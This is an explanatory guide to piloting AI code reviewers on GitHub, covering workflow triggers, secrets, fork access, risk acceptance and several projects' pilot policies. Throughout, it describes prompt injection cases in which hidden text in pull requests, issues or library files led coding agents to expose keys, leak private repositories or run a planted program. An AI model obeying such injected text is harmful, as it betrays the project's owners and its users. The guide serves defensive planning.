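# Piloting an AI code reviewer: which risks to accept, and what to harden before it reviews untrusted contributors

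## How an AI code reviewer works and why the author of the change matters

An AI code reviewer uses a language model to read proposed changes to a program and comment on them. Some also approve or block changes. They work on pull requests, which are sets of code changes that somebody submits for review before the project merges them into its main code. Each pull request has a title, a description and a discussion. On GitHub, the code-hosting site that most of the published guidance is written for, the tool's comments appear in the same thread as those of human reviewers.

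The reviewer has to read whatever the author of a pull request wrote, and it usually does so with some access to the project, such as a key, a token, or permission to post comments or change files. Few teams worry about that combination when the authors are colleagues, but a public project also receives changes from strangers, any of whom can write text that misleads the tool or takes control of it. Teams therefore often try a reviewer first on trusted contributors, meaning people who already have write access (permission to change the repository). They include untrusted contributors, meaning anyone who can open a pull request or comment without write access, later or not at all.

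A hypothetical company with 12 engineers has a private repository, which holds the code for a service it runs, and a public library that outsiders use and improve. Each repository receives 200 pull requests in 90 days. Only people the company has given access can propose changes to the service, while anyone with a GitHub account can propose changes to the library.

### From submission to posted review

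Suppose one of the engineers corrects a date calculation in the private service and opens a pull request. GitHub registers this as an event. A workflow is a configuration file in the repository that lists jobs to run and the events, called triggers, that start them. GitHub runs the jobs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, though some organisations supply their own. Besides the code, a runner may hold secrets, which are keys, tokens or passwords available to the workflow. According to Microsoft's (2026) analysis of AI agents in GitHub workflows, these may include cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, API keys for other services and the token that GitHub issues to the workflow itself. How many secrets are present depends on how the project configured the job.

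The sample workflow in OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* shows the remaining steps in about fifty lines. It starts whenever someone opens, updates or reopens a pull request. Its first step, the checkout, puts a copy of the code on the runner, as it would stand after the merge. A second step fetches the versions before and after the change for comparison. The workflow then starts Codex, a coding agent (a language model that can use tools), and gives it review instructions from a file that the project keeps in the repository.

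The model receives a prompt that contains the project's instructions and the material under review. This material includes the diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes, and often the title, the description and earlier comments. The model returns either text or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file, search the repository, run a command or call GitHub. Software around the model carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. For the date correction, the model might look up every place that calls the changed function and find one that passes a time without a time zone. In OpenAI's sample, a separate job posts the model's final text as a comment on the pull request.

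By then the prompt holds the project's instructions, the engineer's description, the changed code and any files the model opened, in one sequence of text.

### Who holds the secrets

In OpenAI's sample, the agent runs inside the project's own workflow. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes the same arrangement for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The project stores its key for the model as a repository secret, and the workflow passes the key to the agent at each run, so the key is on the same machine where the agent reads the pull request. Anthropic also lets the workflow exchange a temporary identity token for access to the model. This removes the long-lived key from the repository, but the machine still needs a working credential during the review.

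The other common form is a hosted app, which an organisation installs on its repositories but the vendor runs on its own machines. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, a research preview for business customers, several agents examine the change in parallel. Another step checks their findings against the code, and the app posts those that pass as comments on the relevant lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average. The project supplies no runner or model key. The vendor holds the credentials that let the app read code and post comments, and the reviewer cannot access the project's publishing tokens or cloud keys unless someone has committed them to the repository.

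Hosted reviewers can still have broad access. To review a change, Anthropic's app needs read access to the repository and write access to comments and check results. Installing it grants a wider set of permissions, shared with other Claude features, and GitHub doesn't let an organisation accept only some of them. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* can also push a fix to the branch if someone asks for one in a comment and the tool has permission. Anyone checking a hosted reviewer therefore has to read the app's permissions, instead of the workflow file and list of secrets they would read for a reviewer in a workflow.

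### Forks, tokens and the two triggers

A contributor with write access can push a branch to the repository and open a pull request from it. Someone without write access has to fork the repository first, which creates a copy under their own account, then change the copy and open a pull request from there. GitHub gives the workflow runs from these two kinds of pull request very different levels of access.

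The ordinary trigger is `pull_request`. As GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains, a run under this trigger uses the workflow file from the merged version of the code, including any edits the author made to that file. Because a stranger could rewrite the job this way, GitHub makes the workflow's token read-only for forks and withholds other secrets. Under the settings in GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*, a maintainer may also have to approve the run before it starts. Branches in the same repository get the usual token and secrets because their author already has write access, as RunsOn, a vendor of runners, points out. An administrator of a private repository can choose to give forks secrets and write tokens too.

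The `pull_request_target` trigger responds to the same events as `pull_request` but takes the workflow file from the project's default branch, where the pull request's author cannot alter it, so the job gets a token with write access and the secrets of the repository and organisation. Fiedler and Larson (2026), two security engineers at the Python Software Foundation, write in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* that GitHub built the trigger for chores such as labelling pull requests from forks.

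| | `pull_request`, same repository | `pull_request`, fork | `pull_request_target`, fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | The merged version, with the author's edits | The merged version, with the stranger's edits | The project's default branch |
| Workflow token | The usual one | Read-only by default | Read and write, unless the workflow narrows it |
| Other secrets | Available | Withheld by default | Available |
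| Code that a plain checkout copies | The merged version | The merged version | The default branch |

With the safer trigger, `pull_request`, an AI reviewer can't review pull requests from forks, because it needs a secret model key and GitHub withholds secrets from forks. Anthropic says that on public repositories its sample review workflow reviews only pull requests from branches of the same repository. At the invented company, the reviewer would work on every change to the private service but not on outsiders' changes to the library, which are probably the ones where the engineers would most like help. Switching to `pull_request_target` in the workflow file is tempting because it makes the key available. Developers of ordinary tests face the same temptation, and GitHub gives the example of tests that need a private package registry.

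The replacement trigger is dangerous when the workflow also checks out the stranger's version and runs something from it, such as a build script, a test or an installer, because those commands can access the project's secrets. The trigger alone does not run a stranger's code. Security researchers call this combination a "pwn request", and Fiedler and Larson link the malicious releases of the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024 to a workflow with this trigger.

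In June 2026, GitHub released a version of its checkout step that refuses the common forms of the pattern (GitHub, 2026). It then announced that public repositories would block the `pull_request_target` trigger from December 2 unless a policy explicitly allowed it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Private repositories keep the old behaviour.

These defaults help less with AI reviewers than with ordinary tests, because people often start a reviewer by writing a comment. The `issue_comment` trigger also runs with the repository's token and secrets, and the new block does not cover it, although Fiedler and Larson rate it as equally risky. By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions refuse to run unless the person who started them has write access. But when a maintainer requests a review of an outsider's pull request, the check passes and the model still reads the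 outsider's text. Anthropic's hosted app works the same way, reviewing forks only after a comment from someone with write access. GitHub's own framework for AI workflows is more restrictive and blocks runs on pull requests from forks by default, according to GitHub's *Fork Support*.

### Why the reviewer cannot refuse untrusted text

GitHub advises that a workflow using the riskier trigger may inspect a stranger's code as data but must never execute it. A team could follow this advice exactly by fetching the diff as plain text, giving it to the model, and running nothing. That would be enough for a conventional program, such as one that counts changed lines, but not for a language model, which has no equally firm boundary between data and instructions because both reach it as text in the same prompt.

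Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows the text as if it were an instruction from its operator. In a pull request, the text can be in the title, the description, a comment, a file name or the code itself. It can work even when a browser hides it from people viewing the page, because the model often receives the raw source. Microsoft began its research after seeing such attempts in public repositories that used AI tools from several vendors.

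Filtering what the model reads gives only limited protection. OpenAI advises projects to clean up what they feed to the model and to look for hidden text first. This is sensible for titles and descriptions, because a reviewer loses little when a filter strips the invisible parts. But the diff includes code comments, error messages, documentation and test data, and a reviewer that skipped these would miss real defects in them. A filter cannot reliably recognise an instruction by its wording either, since ordinary code is full of sentences that tell a reader what to do. A project can also state in its own instructions that everything from the pull request is untrusted data. Microsoft recommends this as one layer among several, useful for making the agent more predictable and stopping simple exploits.

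Write access does not solve the problem either, although it makes an attack less likely. An engineer at the invented company has little reason to attack the service and a good deal to lose. But the same engineer may paste in an example from a website or copy an outside package into the repository, which puts text written by strangers into a trusted contributor's pull request.

### Misused access and wrong verdicts

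A hijacked reviewer can do harm in two ways, which call for different safeguards. First, it can use a permission or secret in a way its operator did not intend, for example by revealing a key, altering a file or sending private code elsewhere. Microsoft showed that injected text could make Claude Code's GitHub action expose keys on the runner, a flaw Anthropic has since fixed. Second, the reviewer can give a wrong verdict that somebody relies on, either by passing a dangerous change or by raising false alarms about a sound one. This can happen even if the reviewer has no access to secrets or tools, and even without an attacker, since models also miss bugs in code written in good faith.

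The damage from misused access depends on what the runner or app can reach. If the invented company's reviewer runs alongside the token used to publish the library, one successful injection could affect everyone who installs the next release. The damage from a wrong verdict depends on how the project uses the review. Anthropic's hosted reviewer neither approves nor blocks changes, and its check always finishes with a neutral result, but Anthropic explains how a project can read the number of serious findings from that check and make merging depend on it. In such a project, a hostile author who gets the model to report zero findings has met that condition for merging, even if the reviewer had no access worth stealing.

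### Residual risk, acceptance and compensating controls

No setting described so far eliminates either harm, so any team that runs a reviewer accepts some risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose risk vocabulary many security teams use, defines residual risk as the portion of risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures. For the private service, this might be the chance that pasted text misleads the reviewer after the company has removed every secret except the model key.

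Accepting a risk means deciding to proceed despite a stated residual risk. NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (2011) treats acceptance as the appropriate response when the risk is within the organisation's tolerance. NIST's later *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) assigns the decision to a senior official who formally takes responsibility for operating the system. In a firm of 12 people, that official may be the head of engineering. If an engineer switches the reviewer on without telling anyone, the company faces the same risk, but nobody with authority has accepted it.

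A compensating control is a safeguard that makes up for a missing one, and NIST asks that it give equivalent or comparable protection. For an AI reviewer, the usual candidate is mandatory human approval, where an engineer reads the change and decides whether to merge it, regardless of what the tool reported. This can make up for the tool's unproven judgement, provided the engineer actually reads the code. It protects much less against misused access, because by the time the engineer opens the review, the agent has finished its run and any key it exposed has already leaked.

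## Setting up the pilot: repositories, length, owner and assessment

An AI reviewer with too much access can leak a key on its first run, so the team has to assess the tool and decide what it may access before switching it on. The team can only learn whether its comments are any good by letting it comment for a while, in a trial with a set end.

Kubernetes, a large open-source project for running applications across many machines, merged a policy for piloting AI code reviewers, *AI Code Review Tools*, on 7 May 2026. The process starts with a request that names a need and particular repositories. An administration team assesses the tool's privacy and security, then approves or rejects it. An approved tool runs for 90 days, its sponsor reports on the results, and the administrators decide whether to expand, modify or remove it.

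The policy covers tools that automatically review pull requests, such as GitHub Copilot's review feature and CodeRabbit, a commercial hosted reviewer. It excludes security scanners and code generators. Some reviewers, such as OpenAI's, can also push fixes, which makes them hard to separate from code generators, so a team writing its own policy would do better to assess everything the installed tool can do.

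### The need and the repositories

At Kubernetes, a subproject lead or anyone listed as an approver in the repository's top-level ownership file can request a tool by opening a public issue. The issue must describe what the subproject wants to accomplish, explain why already approved tools won't meet that need, and list the pilot repositories and the access requested for the tool. The requester must also acknowledge the project's rules on AI-assisted pull requests.

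Stating the need first gives the team something to judge the pilot against. *Run an experiment to test AI review of Merge Requests*, hestenet's proposal for Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, starts from the complaint that maintainers have to deal with changes written with AI that tend to ignore the project's coding standards or rewrite far more than they should. It therefore proposes two tests, one in which the tool reviews AI-written code and one in which it reviews human-written code. The practical plan is less developed. The proposal names two candidate products, but one so far works only with GitHub, while Drupal runs its own GitLab server. It sets no date, and its remaining tasks don't include assigning an owner or assessing security.

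Kubernetes enables a tool only on the repositories named in the request, not across the whole organisation. It seems to have chosen them largely for their maintainers' enthusiasm. According to Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI*, finding maintainers willing to try a tool was one of the major criteria, and three subprojects, Kueue, JobSet and Agent Sandbox, have been experimenting. Willingness matters because somebody has to read the comments and adjust the settings. But all three repositories are public, so the tool could read text from strangers from the start of these pilots.

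OpenAI gives more cautious advice for a related product that looks for vulnerabilities. *Codex Security* recommends starting with a few repositories and a dedicated group of reviewers, and suggests that teams not yet using GitHub's cloud service begin with lower-risk or non-production code.

"Lower-risk" is ambiguous for the invented company. Its private service is in production and its code is confidential, but only the 12 engineers can submit changes. The library's code is already public, so sending it to a model vendor reveals little, but anyone can submit text to the AI reviewer. The company picks the private service because it can read the vendor's confidentiality terms before the pilot starts, but cannot yet know how the tool would handle a hostile contributor.

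### Assessing the tool before it is on

The sponsor of a Kubernetes pilot does not assess the tool. The project's GitHub Administration Team does that, and records in the public issue:

- the GitHub permissions and OAuth scopes (grants of access to an account) that the tool requires
- the data it reads and where that data goes
- the AI models that process the code
- the vendor's rules for keeping and deleting data
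- security certifications, such as SOC 2, an outside auditor's report on how a vendor protects its customers' data
- whether the project can limit the tool to particular repositories

If the team approves the request, it switches the tool on and applies a default configuration, which repositories may adjust within limits.

OVN-Kubernetes, which provides networking for Kubernetes, used a lighter process a year earlier. On 24 June 2025, Seetharaman (2025), in *Turning on AI code review assistant's in OVN-Kubernetes project*, suggested trying either Copilot or CodeRabbit and invited objections. Two colleagues thought CodeRabbit looked good. Staff at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the body behind both projects, had no specific guidelines and asked only that the project use such tools responsibly. On 26 June, Seetharaman noted that most maintainers were in favour and listed the permissions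 CodeRabbit required, including write access to code. Sixteen minutes later, Seetharaman announced that it was running. The plan was to try it on one repository for a week and discuss it at the next meeting.

Three minutes after the announcement, Dumitru Ceara, who was not a maintainer, asked whether anything prevented the tool from pushing code to any branch or changing other people's comments. Seetharaman knew that a protection rule let only certain people push to the main branch, but still had to check a release branch. The documentation left it unclear whether the tool could change other people's comments. Within two hours a colleague reported that CodeRabbit had filled in the empty description of his pull request. The vendor's support team then replied that the tool could edit only its own comments and did not push code or merge anything.

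That reply described how the product normally behaves, but the permission allowed more. With write access to code, a bug, an injected instruction or a thief with the vendor's credentials could in principle do whatever the branch rules did not block. Nobody in the thread reported any damage, and the informal process had its merits. It was public and covered one repository, and people who had used similar tools gave practical advice, such as running reviews only on request. But the first message should have listed the permissions, so that readers had two days to ask Ceara's question instead of sixteen minutes.

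Permissions can also grow after the tool is on. *Added openwrt-ai github account* (Paul D, 2026) quotes three messages from Hauke Mehrtens, who set up an AI reviewer for OpenWrt, a router software project. In April 2026, Mehrtens gave the reviewer's own account only enough access to manage issues and pull requests, and said he planned to add the reviewer to all of OpenWrt's repositories. The review also needed Anthropic's Claude app, which received write access to code, workflows and several other parts of OpenWrt's main repository. By late May, Mehrtens had approved the app's request for more permissions. An attempt to suspend the app stopped the reviewer from posting comments.

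Vendors also change features. On 1 October 2026, CodeRabbit (2026) added a setting that controls whether authors can use the tool's approval command on their own pull requests, and by default they can. A team that had finished its assessment in the summer would have learned of this only by reading the release notes. Kubernetes' policy does not provide for repeating an assessment when a tool changes. A team can add this step with little effort by having the pilot's owner read the release notes and refuse any new permissions until the assessor has reviewed them.

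### A fixed rule and its side effects

Some organisations decide part of a pilot's setup centrally. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, almost never grants certain permissions to GitHub apps, and its *GitHub Apps* compares such an app to a human user of GitHub. In May 2026, Dianjin Wang told the developers of Apache Cloudberry, a database built on PostgreSQL, that CodeRabbit needs write access to the repository, which the foundation gives only to committers. The foundation's *Committers' FAQs* defines a committer as an individual, so software does not qualify. Copilot was not an option either, because the foundation was unlikely to pay for it.

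A rule like this means that each project doesn't have to repeat the OVN-Kubernetes argument. It also prevents projects from using a tool that others have found useful, and people look for ways around it. Wang suggested that reviewers download a pull request, run an AI tool on their own computer and copy the useful comments back to GitHub. Apache Cloudberry's *Guidelines for AI-assisted Contributions* permits personal tools of this kind, but every pull request still needs a committer's approval.

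A committer who copies the model's comments into the public thread by hand can catch misleading ones before posting them. But this doesn't limit what an agent can reach on the committer's laptop, which may hold login keys for many other systems. Running the agent there on a stranger's pull request could be more dangerous than using a well-confined runner, and no administrator would know about it. A team that refuses or delays a shared reviewer should therefore also say what its members may run locally.

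### Ninety days, then a decision

Kubernetes counts the 90 days from the date the administrators enable the tool. It gives no reason for the figure, but a trial of that length is more likely than a single week to reveal an occasional fault. The invented company receives 200 pull requests in 90 days, or about 16 a week. If a fault appears at random in one pull request in 20, the chance that it does not appear in a week is 0.95 to the power of 16, or about 44 per cent, and over 90 days it is almost certain to appear. If the fault appears in one in 100, the chance that it does not appear is about 85 per cent in a week and 13 per cent in 90 days.

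The calculation works only for faults that ordinary work will trigger. Finding out how the reviewer would respond to an attack requires deliberate tests. If none of the 12 engineers tries to mislead it, 90 days without incident would provide almost no evidence about attacks, and another 90 would add little.

During a Kubernetes pilot, the sponsoring subproject collects feedback from contributors and reviewers. At the end, it posts a summary to the original issue, covering the quality of the reviews (with examples of useful and useless comments), the feedback, any problems and a recommendation. The administrators then consult the sponsor and make the decision. They disable the tool if the pilot fails or nobody wants it any more, and subproject leads can ask for its removal at any time.

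The list of approved tools was empty when Kubernetes merged the policy. As of early December 2026, no assessment or evaluation filed under the policy appears to be public. In a June post, Kubernetes reported that it had introduced CodeRabbit to a few subprojects and that feedback was positive overall after some tuning. If those subprojects were piloting it under the policy, their 90 days ended by 21 September. The post includes no counts or examples of reviews, so it can't replace the evaluations.

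Agent Sandbox appears to use CodeRabbit routinely. Its *Contribution Guidelines* says that CodeRabbit gives pull requests a first review and is configured to signal approval once checks pass and the author has addressed the issues raised. A team should decide whether to give that approval any weight before using the tool becomes routine.

Tuning the tool also complicates the evaluation. In a commit titled *chore*, Agent Sandbox's maintainers excluded generated files and copies of outside packages from CodeRabbit's reviews, and pointed the tool to written guidelines that discourage trivial comments. This probably made the reviews less noisy, but the tool no longer checks outside code that a contributor copies in. Comments from before and after such a change aren't directly comparable, so the owner should record the date of each change.

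At Kubernetes, only maintainers could request Copilot reviews, because contributors needed a licence. The project saw this as a serious obstacle, since it wanted reviews to start without a maintainer asking. For a team worried about hostile text, though, the restriction had the accidental benefit that a maintainer chose every pull request the model read.

The policy does not cover what happens if the 90 days run out and the sponsor posts nothing. Presumably the tool stays on, because somebody has to act to remove it. A stop date is stronger if the tool shuts off unless somebody with authority renews it.

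A finished evaluation may not change much either. Open edX, which develops software for online courses, ran a small pilot of Copilot's reviews. According to the project's announcement, *Github Copilot Reviews*, the feedback wasn't very useful and most participants stopped using the tool. The project opened it to everyone anyway, reasoning that the technology was improving and nobody had found a major concern. That is reasonable when people can choose whether to request a review. But it suggests that usefulness was never going to decide whether the project adopted the tool. A team that wants to decide on usefulness should write down beforehand what result would lead it to remove the tool.

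### When an approved tool moves to another repository

A Kubernetes subproject that wants an approved tool has to file a new issue, but the administrators do not need to repeat the privacy and security assessment. They consider the cost and whether the tool suits the repository. Reusing the assessment saves work and is sound for much of what it covers. For example, the vendor keeps data for the same number of days whichever repository it comes from.

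The assessment covers the tool and its vendor, but the risk from prompt injection depends largely on the repository. None of the required questions addresses prompt injection, and the policy does not distinguish contributors with write access from those without it. A SOC 2 report doesn't solve this, because it normally examines how a vendor runs its systems, not whether a sentence in a pull request can redirect its model.

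If the invented company had copied the Kubernetes policy, approved a reviewer for the private service and then extended that reviewer to the library, Kubernetes' list of questions would have given it the first four rows of the table but not the last four.

| Question | Private service | Public library |
|---|---|---|
| Which permissions does the tool require? | Same | Same |
| Where does the code go, and which models process it? | Same | Same |
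| How long does the vendor keep it? | Same answer, and important because the code is confidential | Same answer, but less important because the code is public |
| Which certifications does the vendor hold? | Same | Same |
| Who can write text that the model reads? | 12 engineers, plus whatever they paste in | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| Which trigger starts the review of an outsider's change? | None needed | One that gives the job a model key despite the fork |
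| Which valuable secrets might be nearby? | Credentials for the service | The token for publishing releases |
| Who suffers if a bad change gets through? | The company and its customers | Everyone who installs the next release |

Extending the reviewer to strangers changes only the four answers that the policy doesn't require. A company could therefore follow the policy exactly and still extend the reviewer without anyone having to consider what strangers might do with it.

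Kubernetes repositories are mostly public, so moving a tool from one to another usually changes the mix of contributors less than it would at the invented company. The administrators can still ask about prompt injection, or treat a repository full of publishing credentials as a poor fit, but whether they do depends on who is on the team that week. Public repositories also differ in which secrets their workflows hold and in whether a reviewer's approval affects merging, so the problem remains even where strangers were contributing from the start.

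A team can reuse the assessment's answers about the vendor, after checking that they are still current, and answer only the last four questions again for each repository. It should do the same when a repository's contributors change, for instance when a company gives an outside contractor write access or makes private code public.

### The invented company's pilot

The engineers want a first reading of each change within an hour, because a colleague's review often doesn't arrive until the next day. One of them, Joanna Reid, writes the request and owns the pilot. A second engineer, who didn't ask for the tool, assesses it, and the head of engineering approves the pilot. A firm of 12 can't maintain an administration team like the one at Kubernetes, but it can have someone besides the person who most wants the tool examine it.

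They choose a reviewer that runs in the company's own workflow under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger. It can post comments but cannot approve or block a change, and an engineer must still review and approve every pull request. The assessment covers Kubernetes' questions and the four that the policy lacks. The assessor reads the workflow file to check which secrets the job receives and what its token allows. Because the code is confidential, the assessor reads the vendor's terms on storing and reusing it most closely.

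The pilot runs on the private repository only, from Wednesday 13 January to Monday 12 April 2027, which is 90 days counting both dates. Reid adds a date check to the workflow so that the review job stops running after 12 April. On the morning of 13 April she deletes the model key, whether or not she has finished her evaluation, which is due a week later. The reviewer stays off unless the head of engineering decides to continue, in which case the pilot gets a new stop date.

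Any engineer can disable the workflow earlier without asking first. They agree to disable it at once if a key appears in a log or comment, or if the tool does something that its permissions should have prevented. An unusually bad review goes into Reid's notes for the evaluation and does not stop the pilot. A colleague takes over these duties when Reid is away so that the pilot always has an owner.

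The pilot excludes the library, even pull requests from the company's own engineers. Those engineers are trusted, but anyone with a GitHub account can comment on their pull requests, and an AI reviewer that reads the discussion would read those comments too.

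## Deciding which risks to accept during the pilot

At the invented company, the head of engineering has to approve the pilot before it starts. That decision is easier to make, and to check later, if they judge seven risks separately, because a team can accept some of them for 90 days but should refuse others outright. Two of the risks, a hijacked reviewer and a leaked secret, depend mainly on who writes the text that the model reads. The other five can happen even if nobody attacks the tool.

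| Risk | Acceptable in a pilot if | Compensating control | Not acceptable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked reviewer | Every author has write access and the tool can only comment | An engineer reads and approves every change | The tool can approve, merge or push code, or can run commands near anything valuable |
| Leaked secret | The only secret within reach is a model key made for the pilot | A spending limit on the key, and someone who can revoke it within minutes | The job can reach publishing tokens, cloud credentials or customer data |
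| Code sent to a vendor | The company's contracts allow it and the vendor's terms limit storage and reuse | None once the code has left | The repository holds customer data, or code that the company has promised to keep in-house |
| Missed bug | Engineers review as thoroughly as they did before | Mandatory human approval, plus the existing tests and scanners | The tool replaces a human reviewer or a scanner |
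| False alarm | Engineers can dismiss a comment without asking anyone | Engineers test a suggested fix before they apply it | A finding can block a merge |
| Runaway cost | Whoever holds the budget has agreed a maximum | A hard limit on the vendor account and a time limit on each run | The bill has no ceiling, or strangers can start runs |
| Outage | Merging does not wait for the tool | Ordinary human review | The project requires a finished AI review before merging |

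### When nobody is attacking

A reviewer that uses an outside model sends code to the vendor on every run, so the company has to decide whether to accept that before the first run. The decision depends largely on which account the tool uses. According to Anthropic's security documentation from 2025, commercial terms apply to team, enterprise and API customers, while separate consumer terms apply to people on individual plans, who set their own preferences about training on their data. An engineer who pastes the same code into a personal account may therefore send it under terms the company has not read.

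AI code review can expose more than code. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) describes how internal images from more than 300 organisations ended up in public repositories during AI-assisted code reviews. Whoever assesses the tool should ask where it puts the files it creates, as well as where it sends the files it reads.

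Missed bugs are an easy risk to accept as long as engineers don't assume that a change is safe because the tool has no comments on it. To reduce false alarms, Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, an action that looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests, deliberately excludes several kinds of problem, including denial of service, exhaustion of memory or processor time, and missing rate limits. A change that gets no comments could therefore still bring the server down. Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code* tells users that the reviews should complement manual review, not replace it. Human approval is a good compensating control because a bug does no harm until somebody merges it.

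False alarms mostly waste time. If the reviewer raised two on each of the 200 pull requests, and each took five minutes to dismiss, the engineers would lose about 33 hours in 90 days, or just under three hours each, which is tolerable in a trial. A false alarm that comes with a plausible fix can do more damage, since an engineer in a hurry may apply the fix and break working code.

Anthropic's action limits cost by default because it stops each analysis after 20 minutes and doesn't review a pull request again at every new commit. Reviewing 200 pull requests once each would take at most about 67 hours. If the project turned on reviews for every commit and pull requests averaged ten commits, the maximum would rise to 667 hours, and Anthropic warns that this setting may also produce more false alarms. The company running the pilot also needs a spending limit on its account, because the time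 limit doesn't restrict the number of runs.

An outage can happen because the vendor's service goes down or because the model declines to answer. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, gave five models 43 hostile posts found on GitHub. Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the hidden instructions, but it returned no answer to 22 of the posts, and to 6 even after the researchers had removed the hidden text. In a project that can't merge without a finished review, text that makes the model refuse would hold up a change. To test whether the invented company has avoided this dependence, Joanna Reid, the pilot's owner, will delete the model key on the morning of 13 April. Merging should carry on as normal.

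### What a colleague could do anyway

The main argument for accepting the other two risks is that trusted contributors are identifiable and could already do similar harm directly. If one of the 12 engineers wanted to steal the model key, rewriting the review job would be easier than tricking the reviewer, because the job runs from the engineer's own branch. The company knows who the engineer is and can find the change in the repository's history, which is enough to deter most people. On this view, the reviewer adds almost nothing to the risk the company took when it gave the engineer write access.

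This argument is sound for a dishonest colleague, but it holds only if the account's owner is the one using it, the reviewer can access no more than the author can, and the author wrote the text.

In November 2026, attackers used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that their program ran in more than 1,800 repositories, about 3 per cent of those targeted, and took workflow secrets and cloud credentials. If someone stole an engineer's account, the company could identify the account but not the person behind it, so the prospect of being caught would not deter the thief. The rest of the argument still holds. A thief with an engineer's write access can rewrite the workflow as easily as the engineer can, so a stolen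 account is dangerous with or without an AI reviewer.

A more serious problem for the argument is that the reviewer may have more access than the contributor. A hosted reviewer may be able to read every repository in an organisation, while a contractor can write to only one. Someone who could steer the reviewer from the contractor's account could reach code that the account cannot open directly. The same problem can arise between a public and a private repository. In July 2026, researchers at Noma Security disclosed a flaw in GitHub's framework for AI workflows. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes how an outsider could obtain data from private repositories by posting one issue in a public one. The outsider needed no access to the private code because the agent already had it. If the invented company gave one reviewer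 a single credential for both of its repositories, a stranger's comment on the library could put the confidential service at risk.

The assumption about who wrote the text fails most often, because honest engineers paste in other people's code. For a 2026 brief, researchers at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, altered a copy of an ordinary open-source library and asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test the library's security. Text in the library's files led both agents to run a program that the researchers had planted. Both agents were in a mode that checks which commands they may run without asking the user, and that check failed. Both vendors offer this mode as a safer alternative to unrestricted use. When the researchers asked two of the underlying models directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither found any.

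The AI Now Institute had two situations in mind. In the first, a library's maintainer deliberately tries to harm its users, as one did in 2026 by adding a destructive instruction for AI agents to a testing library. Claude Code noticed the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not. In the second, an attacker takes over a legitimate library and publishes a malicious version, which automated updates then bring into other projects. A company that asks an agent to vet those updates as a precaution would be exposing the agent to the malicious text.

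How much this evidence applies to a pilot depends on what the reviewer can read and run. The agents in the test could read a whole library and run commands. A reviewer that can only read a diff and return text could not have started the planted program. In many projects it would not see the library's files either, because an update changes only a version number in the diff. The danger returns if the project copies outside packages into its repository, or if the reviewer downloads them to see what has changed. During a pilot, the company can have an engineer review pull requests that update such packages, without using the tool.

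The check that decides who is trusted can also fail. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* describes a flaw in the permission check in Anthropic's GitHub action that let outsiders submit content the workflow treated as trusted. Projects had to upgrade to get the fix.

For the invented company's private service, the argument covers a dishonest engineer and, for the most part, a stolen account, but not text that an honest engineer pastes in. The company can accept that risk only because the reviewer can do no more than post comments and, at worst, reveal a model key with a spending limit. Microsoft advises teams to treat an AI workflow as high-risk when it reads untrusted GitHub content and also has secrets, tools for reading files, or a way to communicate externally. The private service's reviewer would meet that description whenever an engineer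 pasted in a stranger's text.

### Anthropic's notice and what it leaves to the user

Anthropic has published its own version of this decision for the security review action that *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* introduced in August 2025. The company warns in the documentation that the action is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that projects should use it only on "trusted PRs". Hardening means changing permissions, inputs and isolation so that an attack is less likely to work or does less damage.

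The notice has most of the parts of a risk acceptance. Anthropic names the residual risk and sets a boundary on the tool's use. For projects with outside contributors, it also recommends a compensating control, a GitHub setting that makes workflows wait for a maintainer's approval. But Anthropic has accepted only the risk of offering the tool in this condition. The user has to keep the tool inside the boundary, and loses the keys if an attack works.

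Deciding which risks to accept begins with defining a trusted pull request. The notice refers to trusted pull requests, a narrower category than pull requests from trusted people. An engineer's change that copies in an unfamiliar package comes from a trusted contributor, but AI Now's experiment makes it hard to call the whole change trusted.

Approving an outsider's run responsibly is harder than the setting suggests, because the maintainer has to look for instructions to the model as well as malicious code, and GitHub's web page may not display those instructions. Nakibly and Babo reproduce an issue in gemini-cli, Google's command-line coding agent, that looks like an ordinary bug report on the page, but its raw text also contains a block addressed to the project's own AI agent. A maintainer would have to open the raw text to see that block.

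Forks don't get the model key by default, so the boundary matters most for projects that have changed their trigger or settings to let the action review forks.

The user also becomes responsible for what the agent does. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, Claude Code has only the permissions the user grants, and the user is responsible for checking proposed commands before approving them. This is reasonable when someone is at the keyboard, but an automated workflow has nobody to ask. Anthropic notes that when no user is present, Claude Code also skips the safeguard of checking that a person trusts a codebase before its first run there. The team has to make these decisions in advance, through the permissions it gives the job.

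Anthropic's advice is not entirely consistent. Its help article on the same feature recommends setting up the action for all repositories that contain production code, where it will then review every new pull request automatically. The article does not mention prompt injection or the limit to trusted pull requests. The invented company's library is production code, and strangers contribute to it, so a team that started from the help article could install the tool exactly where the notice warns against using it. Where the two conflict, the notice is the safer guide because it describes what the tool can withstand.

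### How often hostile text turns up

Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the page hides from people but that an AI agent would receive. Most of the items were from June to September 2026, and the rest went back to August 2025. After reviewing thousands of candidates by hand, they found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one per 3.3 million items. Most were in issues, where projects often use AI to sort new reports. Only 4 of the 43 were in pull requests, and only 2 targeted a code review agent.

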